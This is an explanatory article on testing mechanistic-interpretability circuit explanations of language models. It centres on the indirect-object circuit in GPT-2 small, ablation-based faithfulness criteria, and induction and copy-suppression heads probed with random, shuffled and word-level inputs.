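# Testing Circuit Explanations of Language Models with Random, Synthetic and Adversarial Inputs

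## What is a circuit explanation, and how is it usually checked?

A circuit explanation describes how a language model carries out one task. It consists of a small set of the model's components (the circuit), what each component does, and the procedure they carry out together. These explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers usually find a circuit on one narrow set of sentences and check it on more sentences of the same kind. Some have also tested circuits on random tokens, on inputs designed to distinguish between two rival explanations, and on sentences meant to make the explanation fail. Most of these tests started from the same circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

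### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. The model first converts each input token into a vector and adds a vector for its position. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and is only the sum of the starting vector and what earlier layers have added.

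Attention heads and MLP blocks write to the model's residual stream. An attention head carries information from one position to another, while an MLP block (a small feed-forward network) transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for 144 heads in total. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

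Leaving aside a rescaling step, the output of a head at position i is

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. No position can attend to a later one. The shares come from two further matrices, W_Q and W_K: the head scores each pair of positions by xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ and scales the scores into positive shares that sum to one. So W_Q and W_K settle where the head looks, and W_V and W_O settle what it writes from there. Researchers call these halves QK and OV. The split matters for testing, because "attends to the earlier copy of this token" is a statement about QK and "copies the name it attends to" is a statement about OV, and an experiment can confirm either one while leaving the other untouched.

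### Circuits and ablation

Researchers can draw the whole model as a graph M, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the information passing between them as edges. A circuit C is a part of this graph that a researcher claims is responsible for some behaviour. To test the claim, the researcher ablates everything outside C, which means replacing each component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input.

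Replacing a component's output with zero is the obvious choice, but an arbitrary one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which described the GPT-2 circuit, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a kind of constant. It used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation, the other common choice, substitutes the component's output on one different, "corrupted" input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both methods delete information that varies across the reference set but preserve information that is constant across it.

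The reference set therefore determines what counts as the task. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so the averages kept the grammatical information that a name appears at a given position, but not the information that one name appears twice. If they had averaged over their ordinary test sentences, in which one name always appears twice, every ablated head would still have carried that information. They also averaged within each sentence template separately, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Other procedures differ in these details. For example, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a mean for each token position over 20,000 samples.

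### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "John" is the subject (S), and its two occurrences are S1 and S2. "Mary" is the indirect object (IO). Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, each with the first two names in both orders, and filled them in using a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects.

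Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56 and gives IO a higher logit than S 99.3% of the time. In a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 would make IO about 35 times as probable as S. The mean probability of IO is only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

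According to the explanation, GPT-2 small lists the names so far (Mary, John, John), drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Twenty-six attention heads, grouped into seven classes, carry out these steps.

| Class | Heads | Stated function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after S1, record that S came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and write its position |
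| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to S2 and turn the Name Movers away from S |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to IO and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
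| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but replaced one head's input to a chosen set of later components with its output from the three-name version of that sentence, only along paths that did not pass through other heads. If the logit difference fell, the head was affecting it through those components. They first found the Name Movers, then the S-Inhibition Heads that influence where the Name Movers attend, and then the heads that feed into the S-Inhibition Heads.

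Path patching finds heads that matter, but showing what each one does requires separate evidence, which is stronger for some heads than for others. The evidence is good for the Name Movers, which on average give IO 0.59 of their attention. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues passed names through only the OV half of each head, as though the head attended to them perfectly. The same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

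For the S-Inhibition Heads, they separated two signals, one for which name repeats and one for where that name first appeared. They patched in outputs from sentences with one or both signals altered, and the resulting logit difference was close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The position signal therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal.

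The evidence is weaker for the earlier heads in the circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score. In an IOI sentence this would promote the word after the first "John", which doesn't help with the task. The induction heads seem to serve as pointers to S1 instead, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how. They also list several checks on the weights of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads that they did not have time to make.

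The circuit consists of 26 heads plus the MLP blocks, which the explanation does not cover. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running throughout. When they ablated all the MLP blocks after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the circuit runs with all other heads ablated, and F(M) the average for the whole model. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26-head circuit, the gap is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56.

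A circuit can match the model's output and still omit parts of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues encountered this when they ablated all three Name Movers at once and lost only 5% of the logit difference, because the Backup Name Movers had taken over. They illustrate the problem with a model in which two identical sub-circuits run in parallel and feed into an OR. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small symbolic example. The input X is 0 or 1, two nodes copy it (A = X and B = X), and the output is Y = A OR B. If B is set to 0, the output is still X, so the circuit {A} agrees with the model on every input, as do {B} and {A, B}. Faithfulness therefore cannot distinguish the three circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, if anything, because it rules out the correct answer, {A, B}, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}.

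Completeness is the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose. Circuit and model should stay alike when both lose the same parts, so that for every subset K of C,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.

If C = {A} and K = {A}, removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it outputs 0 whatever the input. The model still has B and outputs X. The circuit {A} therefore fails, while {A, B} passes.

Minimality guards against the opposite fault, idle parts. For every node v in C there should be some subset K of the other nodes for which

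|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The condition needs the words "some subset" because of cases like the OR. Removing only A from {A, B} changes nothing, but removing A after B destroys the behaviour. A therefore belongs in the circuit, so a minimal circuit in this sense is not necessarily the smallest.

The IOI circuit passes the minimality test, though narrowly in places. Given a suitable K, every head shifts the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness gaps were small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads, but a deliberate search found subsets with large gaps. Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no Backup or Negative Name Movers. It matches the model's average score more closely than the full circuit does, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46, but it is a worse account of the model, since even random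 choices of K show that it is incomplete.

Later papers have changed the formulas, and one of the words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of a fully ablated model, F(∅), and reports faithfulness as a ratio:

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1. "Completeness" there is the same ratio with F(M∖C) in place of F(C), which means ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, and the ideal score is 0. This tests the older condition only for K = C. It takes far less compute and catches the OR case, but it misses any discrepancy that appears only when part of the circuit, but not all of it, is missing. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes scoring both a circuit and its complement as standard practice, but cautions that two low scores mean only that neither part can reproduce the model alone.

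The three original criteria are still in use. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies them to newer models and reports a set of 189 heads that, run alone, outperforms the intact model. On prompts with rare labels, the set's margin for the right answer is 1.26 under resample ablation and 1.62 under mean ablation, compared with 1.14 for the full model. A circuit that outperforms the model also fails to match it, and here the size of the mismatch depends on the ablation method.

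### Three claims behind one score

A circuit explanation contains three claims, and a test may check only one of them. The sufficiency claim is that the circuit's components can do the task without the rest of the model. The function claim is that each head does what its description states. The algorithm claim is that the circuit as a whole follows the stated procedure, which for IOI means that the model drops duplicated names.

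Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, similarly distinguish where a computation happens from what it computes, and show that the usual criteria can allow many answers to both questions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), which is small enough that they could enumerate every candidate circuit. Many sub-networks reproduced the behaviour perfectly. A single sub-network could be interpreted as logic gates in several ways, and both of the algorithms they tried matched the network's internal states without error. GPT-2 small is too large for this enumeration, so the extent of the ambiguity there is unknown, but the criteria don't rule it out.

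A faithfulness score over one family of templates does not establish that a circuit is sufficient, because the score compares only the average logit differences of the model and the circuit. Suppose the model had a logit difference of 3.5 on every sentence, and the circuit had 7 on half of them and 0 on the other half. The averages would match, even though the circuit was off by 3.5 on every sentence. The score also depends on the ablation, which still lets the circuit receive any information that stays constant across the templates.

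A good score also does not show that the components are specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) automatically extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five newer models. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different extraction method. This shows that components can matter to a task merely because they matter to every task. The result does not necessarily apply to circuits made of heads, because these circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left out of theirs.

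The function and algorithm claims are less well supported, because the templates don't separate possibilities that the explanation needs to distinguish. In every IOI sentence, the name that appears twice is also the subject of the last clause, so "drop the duplicated name" and "drop the subject of the last clause" always give the same answer. Wang and colleagues use the second rule to introduce the task and the first to state the algorithm. More sentences from the same templates can't separate the two rules, but a sentence in which both names appear twice can, and they wrote some. The same problem affects claims about heads, since a head that attends from S2 to S1 might respond to any repeated token or only to repeated names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists measuring one quantity and making a claim about another among the field's recurrent faults.

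Different inputs can pull these possibilities apart, though a failure does not always count against the explanation.

| Test input | Passing would show | Failing would show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out: new sentences from the same templates | The score does not hang on the sentences that produced the circuit | The circuit fits its own sample, and even sufficiency is in doubt |
| Random-token: tokens drawn at random, then repeated | The head's attention or copying rule works without grammar or meaning | The rule needs real language or the description is wrong; the head may still do its job in IOI sentences |
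| Synthetic: sentences that vary one property, such as the position of S1 | The head responds to the property that its description names | A rival description fits the head better |
| Adversarial: for instance, both names occur twice | The explanation predicts the model's behaviour even where trouble seemed likely | A counterexample, which limits or refutes the function or algorithm claim |

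## How is an attention head tested on random tokens?

In ordinary text, a head can attend to the right token for several reasons. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. After the single token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations it learned from its training text, such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan". A head that attends to the earlier "athan" here may do so because it matched the two "N"s, because "athan" often follows "N", or because "athan" looks like part of a name.

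Random tokens rule out most of these alternatives. A researcher draws random tokens from the vocabulary, so that the sequence has no grammar, no meaning and hardly any familiar word pairs, and then repeats the sequence. The first copy is unpredictable, but from the second token of the second copy onwards, each token can be predicted, though only by finding the same place in the first copy. A head that still attends to the right place must be matching tokens, unless it attends a fixed number of positions back, which needs a separate control. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads on random sequences to exclude heads that attend to tokens which would fit well next but have not followed the current token before.

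An induction head relies on a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose "q r" occurs early in a sequence and "q" then comes up again. The induction head should attend to "r", but its attention score depends only on the residual stream at the two positions, and the token "r" carries no information about what came before it. The earlier head must first attend from "r" to "q" and write "the previous token was q" at the position of "r", so that the induction head can match it to the second "q". Researchers therefore look for previous-token heads and induction heads together. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their standard one-layer models.

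### Scores for matching and copying

Olsson and colleagues scored heads on three properties, averaging each score over ten examples. For prefix matching, which depends on the QK half of a head, they generated 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. The score is the average attention from each token to the token that followed it in earlier repeats. They describe the score as using the preceding token instead, but this conflicts with their explanation that the head attends to the token induction would predict next. They also put a start-of-sequence marker in front. Without it, some heads that matched prefixes in real text got anomalously low scores, so a low score can result from how the test sequence is constructed.

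Copying depends on the OV half and can be tested without repeating the token sequence. Olsson and colleagues took 25 random tokens, computed the effect of the head's output on every logit, subtracted the mean effect and set negative values to zero. They then compared how much the head raised the logit of the token it attended to with how much it raised the logits of all the tokens in the sequence, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1.

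The third score, which measures attention to the previous token, is computed on an example of training text, not random tokens. Neighbouring words in real text are usually related by grammar or meaning, so this score is a weaker test of whether the head attends to the previous token regardless of either.

A head can score well on prefix matching without copying the token it finds. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, meaning that they attended to the right token but lowered its output score. The prefix-matching and copying scores form a continuum across heads, although some heads score far above chance. In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with measures that Olsson and colleagues computed directly from the heads' weights, which is some evidence that the scores reflect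 more than a quirk of the test sequences.

### The indirect-object heads on repeated tokens

Wang and colleagues used a similar test to check whether the earlier heads of the IOI circuit still behave as described when the input is not an IOI sentence. They drew 100 tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated them once, giving 200 positions. They averaged the attention Aᵢⱼ from position i to each of three positions: the one just before it (i − 1), the earlier copy of the same token (i − 100), and the one after that copy (i − 99).

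A sequence of five tokens shows how this works:

p q r s t p q r s t

Position 7 holds the second q. The previous token is p at position 6, the earlier copy is q at position 2, and the token after that copy is r at position 3. With five tokens instead of 100, the offsets are 1, 5 and 4. A head that spread its attention evenly over the seven available positions would give each target 1/7, or about 0.14. Averaged over the whole second copy, it would score about 0.13 for both duplicates and induction.

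In the full test there are far more positions to choose from, so even attention earns much less:

| Score | Attention averaged | Target at position 7 of the example | Score for even attention, 100 tokens repeated | IOI heads that scored high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | i to i − 1, all positions | 6 (p) | 0.025 | 4.11 and 2.2, the top two |
| Duplicate | i to i − 100, second copy | 2 (q) | 0.007 | 3.0 and 0.1, in the top three |
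| Induction | i to i − 99, second copy | 3 (r) | 0.007 | 5.5 and 6.9, in the top five |

For copying, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of the head's output with the unembedding vector of the token that comes next:

h(x)ᵢ · W_U[B]

W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, and W_U[B] is its vector for token B. At position 7 of the example, B is r. A positive value means the head's output points towards r. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads that contributed most to the next token.

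These ranks are far better than chance. If the 144 heads were ranked at random, two heads named in advance would take the top two places once in 10,296 tries, and both would make the top five about once in 1,030. The copying result is less striking, since it would occur by chance about once in 54 tries. However, a head's rank does not show how much of its attention goes to the target.

A high score also doesn't mean that a head is in the circuit. Since head 0.10 failed the duplicate test, one of the top three heads must be outside the circuit's Duplicate Token class. The circuit has only four Induction Heads, so at least one of the top five scorers for induction isn't one of them. Wang and colleagues claim that the test validates only 5.5 and 6.9. They call the other two Induction Heads, 5.8 and 5.9, "fuzzy" because their attention is less clear even in IOI sentences. Head 5.8 gives less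 than 0.1 of its attention to the token after S1, and 5.9 also attends to tokens before S.

The duplicate test also helps show whether the Duplicate Token Heads respond to any repeated token or only to repeated names. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 respond to repeated tokens in general. In ordinary web text, Wang and colleagues saw head 0.10 attend mostly to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, the head attended to its earlier occurrence. This suggests that 0.10 detects repeated names.

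The random-token test also changes the distance between the two copies of a token. They are always 100 positions apart, whereas S1 and S2 in the IOI templates are at most about a dozen tokens apart. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues describe head 0.10 as attending to duplicates "in a short range". The head may therefore have failed the test because the tokens were not names, because the earlier copy was too far away, or both. Repeating a sequence of ten random tokens would help separate the two explanations.

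Wang and colleagues found that most of the later heads classed as Name Movers, Backup Name Movers and Negative Name Movers also wrote in the direction of the next token on repeated random sequences, with the Negative Name Movers pushing its score down. The IOI explanation did not predict this, since the sequences contained few names and nobody had ablated the Name Movers, which is when the backups are supposed to step in. Some backups must have been among these heads, because only five of the 13 heads in the three classes are not backups. Wang and colleagues concluded that the heads help to predict the next token from context more generally. "Name mover" therefore accurately describes what they do in IOI sentences but is too narrow as a general description. The result does not show where the heads attended, because the dot product measures only what a head writes.

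### Shuffling the second copy

In a repeated sequence, every target lies at a fixed distance. A head that always attended 99 positions back would get a perfect induction score without matching any tokens, and GPT-2's position vectors make such a head possible in principle. In addition, each token in the second copy has occurred before and is predictable from the earlier order, so a part of the model that is more active during the second copy could be responding to either property.

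Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested for duplicates by shuffling the second copy. Their sequence has 60 random tokens followed by a random permutation of the same 60. With five tokens, it might look like this:

p q r s t r t s q p

Every token in the second half has still occurred before, but no longer at a fixed distance. For example, the second q, at position 9, comes seven places after the first. The order has also changed, since r followed q the first time and p follows it now. In a random permutation of 60 tokens, on average one token keeps its old distance and about one pair of neighbouring tokens stays together in the same order.

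The shuffled sequence therefore still repeats tokens, but what followed a token the first time no longer predicts what follows it the second time. A duplicate-token head can still attend from the second q to the first. An induction head that promotes r now promotes the wrong token, so it should no longer help predict the actual next token. Its attention may not change, however, because the simplest induction heads match a single token and would still attend to r at position 3. To tell such a head apart from a duplicate-token head, a researcher still has to check whether it attends to position 2 or position 3. Olsson and colleagues also saw induction heads that match several preceding tokens, and shuffling would disrupt that match.

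Cao and colleagues applied the test to parts of weight matrices instead of whole heads. They split each matrix in GPT-2 small into thousands of components, each of which reads one direction in its input, writes one direction in its output, and is active only on some tokens. If eₜ is a component's activity at position t, then

probe score = (mean |eₜ| in the second half) − (mean |eₜ| in the first half)

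over four sequences, or 240 tokens in each half. Because heads in a layer share an output matrix, Cao and colleagues assigned a component to a head only if at least a quarter of its input direction, measured by squared length, came from that head.

The results agree with Wang and colleagues' labels. A component from duplicate-token head 3.0 ranked first on shuffled tokens and second on a similar test with 12 repeated first names, which fits the earlier finding that 3.0 responds to repeated tokens of any kind. Cao and colleagues tested induction head 5.5 on tokens repeated in the same order. The component they had singled out in an IOI sentence ranked fifth, and three other components of the head ranked second, sixth and seventh.

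The score always compares later positions with earlier ones, so a component whose activity grew along the sequence would also score high. Testing on a sequence of 120 tokens with no repeats would detect such a component. The tests also don't show whether each component responds to only one of the two properties. Testing the component from 5.5 on shuffled tokens and the component from 3.0 on unshuffled ones would show this.

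### When the test is also the definition

Wang and colleagues adopt Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head, run the test and report that heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass. Using this result as evidence that they are induction heads is circular, because an induction head is defined as a head that passes the test.

The test is not circular as a prediction about the two heads, because Wang and colleagues had picked them out in IOI sentences, using path patching and the heads' attention from S2 to the token after S1. The heads could have ranked anywhere on random tokens, as the failure of head 0.10 shows. Their high ranks are evidence that they follow a general matching rule and that their attention in IOI sentences does not depend entirely on grammar or names.

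The test doesn't measure what matters most for IOI, which is whether these heads pass the position of S1 to the S-Inhibition Heads. The copying test measures a behavior that the IOI explanation doesn't use, and none of the random-token scores measure whether a later head reads the position signal. Evidence that a later head reads it still comes from path patching on IOI sentences.

Cao and colleagues found another reason for caution when they looked for the components of head 5.5 that make it attend from the second "John" to "went" in the sentence about Mary and John. The largest contributors responded to names in general and to tokens after names in general, and removing them eliminated the attention pattern. But a rule this general would also point to "and", which follows "Mary", and it could not find a match among random tokens, because few of them are names. The head may use different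 information in the two settings. The decomposition may also be too coarse, as Cao and colleagues think, because it had no component for "token after John". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the behaviour being explained, and caution that an explanation accurate on one dataset does not in general transfer to another.

### The same scores on larger models

Researchers still use these scores, usually with 50 tokens instead of 100. Fifty is the default in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses it for GPT-2 and the Pythia models, with shorter sequences for models with small contexts. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014 on 50 repeated tokens, twice what it scores on 100, so low scores from different set-ups are not directly comparable.

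*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) averages over 1,000 sequences and requires the 50 tokens to be distinct. Wang and colleagues drew their tokens independently. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, roughly one in ten of their 100-token sequences would contain an accidental repeat, which gives a head a second place to match. The 2026 paper tracks the prefix-matching score through training, including in models that run the same layers several times. In those models, it scores each pass separately because the same head can receive different input and play a different role on each pass.

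The test can also rule out an explanation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checks whether they are just induction heads. It scores all 1,024 heads on 30 sequences and counts a head as an induction head only if it is above the 95th percentile for both prefix matching and copying. The opinion heads do not meet this criterion. The copying score compares a head's effect on the right token with its effect on 512 random tokens from outside the sequence. This is better than a raw dot product, which grows with the size of the head's output and would be high for a head that raised every logit equally. The cut-off is less satisfactory, because about 51 heads will exceed the 95th percentile on each score in any model of this size, however strong or weak its induction heads are, and a head just below the cut-off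 may still match prefixes quite well.

Scores also depend on which tokens the researcher draws. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tests SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text, on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture. Broadly similar heads match prefixes in all three cases, but their scores vary.

Many of these works measure prefix matching but not copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice by citing an earlier experiment in which researchers removed heads in order of copying score, starting with the lowest. The model's total copying ability fell almost linearly from the start. If nearly every head copies a little, a copying score identifies induction heads poorly. This is a good reason not to use copying alone, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because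 the heads that Olsson and colleagues found in larger models match prefixes and then suppress the token.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides some direct evidence that copying matters. It traces which training examples promote induction heads in Pythia models, and its method works better with a score for the whole head than with one for attention alone.

Prefix matching on random tokens is also a point of comparison for heads that follow more abstract patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this test to compare ordinary induction heads with "symbolic induction heads", which the paper studies on patterns such as ABA and ABB. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy concepts instead of exact tokens, and a random sequence contains no concept for them to copy.

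## Does a head do the same thing in ordinary text as on random tokens?

A head that copies whole words could fail every random-token test and still matter a great deal in ordinary text. A head can also pass the test but do something else in the task a researcher wants to explain. The duplicate test on random tokens probably missed what head 0.10 of the IOI circuit does in ordinary text, since the head failed the test but attends to repeated names in web text. The evidence on word-copying heads is more extensive and comes from larger models.

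### Copying tokens and copying words

Language models often split a word into several tokens, such as "w", "ax" and "wing" for "waxwing". An ordinary induction head copies these tokens one at a time. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* searches Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b for heads that copy the whole word at once.

Its test adds one meaningful word to a random sequence. The prompt contains some random tokens and "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens again, so "waxwing" should come next. A corrupted version replaces everything before the line break with other tokens, so the model can no longer tell what comes next. The experimenters run the corrupted prompt, but at the last random token they replace one head's output with its output from the intact prompt. This should make "w", the first token of "waxwing", more likely if the head carries only the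 next token, and should also make the second token, "ax", more likely after "w" if the head carries the whole word.

Each head gets two scores:

concept copying = mean over c of [P(c₂ | patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted)]

token copying = mean over r of [P(r₁ | patched) − P(r₁ | corrupted)]

Here c₂ is the second token of a meaningful word or name c, and r₁ is the first token of a random string r that replaces c. The 1,024 words and names come from a dataset of facts about people, places and things.

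Single heads have tiny effects on c₂. The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b, for head 14.1, is 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next head scores roughly a tenth of that. As a control, the experimenters measured the effect on the second token of random strings. In all four models, the largest effects were at most a third as large as for meaningful words, which suggests that the heads do not simply carry several arbitrary tokens at a time.

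The two groups of heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". Prefix matching counts only attention to the next token, so it would tend to rank concept heads low even on real words. Some heads do both, such as head 11.2, which has the model's third-highest token copying score but also attends to the ends of words.

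Ablation gives stronger evidence than the scores do. The experimenters wrote prompts with a list of ten words followed by a second list, which the model had to finish. The second list repeated the words, capitalised them, translated them into English or gave synonyms or antonyms. They then mean-ablated the top heads on each score. In Llama-2-7b the two groups came apart clearly:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
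|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalise English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words when either group is ablated, because the other group can also do it. A researcher who ablated only one group would wrongly conclude that it played no part. The same mistake can occur with the two parallel sub-circuits that feed into an OR.

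Without the top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrases sentences it would otherwise copy exactly. Asked to repeat a sentence from a novel, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" and dropped a clause, but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The other models' versions of the code were not equivalent.

The separation is less clean in OLMo-2-7b, where ablating concept heads also harms the copying of random tokens, and in Pythia-6.9b, where ablating token heads also harms translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* speculates that the two kinds of copying may not have separated yet in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models.

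The translation results are also harder to interpret because, in both Llama models, the top concept head doubles as the top "function vector" head, which carries information about which task the prompt calls for. Ablating it could therefore harm translation by removing information about the task, even if the model still represents the word. In another test, the experimenters inserted the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. Llama-2-7b then tended to give the word from the Spanish prompt, in Chinese. Inserting the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. As a group, then, the concept heads do carry word meanings, even though the top head is in both groups.

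### Passing the test for the wrong reason

Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 are examples of the second error, because they score well on copying but the IOI circuit uses only their position signal.

A repeated random sequence can also give the same high score to heads with different matching rules. Suppose A B C occurs early in a text and A B appears again later. One head might attend to C whenever B matches, while another does so only if A matches too. In the second copy of a repeated sequence, every token after the first matches the first copy, and so does the token before it, so both heads succeed almost everywhere.

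Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguished two such heads in GPT-2 small by varying the length of the match. With a single matching random token, head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that induction predicts, while head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there. With two or more matching tokens, head 5.1's share rose above 0.7.

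They then took passages from the training distribution in which at least two tokens matched, and replaced one so that only the nearest still did. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still averaged 0.43. The distinction they found on random tokens therefore holds in ordinary text. It may also explain why 5.5 belongs to the IOI circuit and 5.1 does not. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", the first "John" follows "and" while the second follows a comma, so only one token matches.

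### Head 10.7 across ordinary text

Researchers can also start from ordinary text and ask how much of a head's behaviour one description covers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) did this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which the IOI explanation calls a Negative Name Mover. They claim that the head mainly performs copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love". Head 10.7 attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

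This is a claim about all the text that GPT-2 was trained on, so they tested it on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of that text. They first sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample,

- the model was already predicting a token from earlier in the text, among its ten most likely tokens at that stage
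- that token was among the two that the head attended to most
- it was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the model was predicting before the head acted. The logit lens converts an intermediate residual stream into logits as though it were the final one.

The head's weights agree with the description. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores fall most. In a second test, the head was given a prediction of one token and could attend to any token in the vocabulary. It attended most to the predicted token in 95.7% of cases. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, so a head that merely matched similar vectors might also pass this test. The match was much weaker when the prediction was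 replaced with the token itself, which counts against that explanation.

### Keeping only the claimed behaviour

The weight checks show that head 10.7 can suppress copies, but not how much else it does. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output and compared the effect with that of removing all of it.

A head's output at position i is a sum with one term for each position j that it can attend to, and they restricted this sum in two ways. For the OV half, they kept only the part of each term that lowers the score of the token at position j. If the head attends to "love", this keeps its effect on "love" and removes its effects on other words, except those with similar output vectors. For the QK half, they kept only the terms for the 5% of earlier tokens (ten out of 200, for example) that the model was predicting most strongly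 at position i, and mean-ablated the others.

They measured the damage by the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the altered model's, averaged over OpenWebText. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The share of the head's effect that the description explains is

1 − D(only copy suppression) / D(head mean-ablated)

If removing the head moved the predictions by 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression moved them by 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's effect. The measured share was 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with the OV restriction alone, and 95.2% with the QK restriction alone. So most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes rather than which tokens it attends to. Copy suppression describes the head best in the 1% of cases where removing the head has the greatest effect, with a share of 88.1%.

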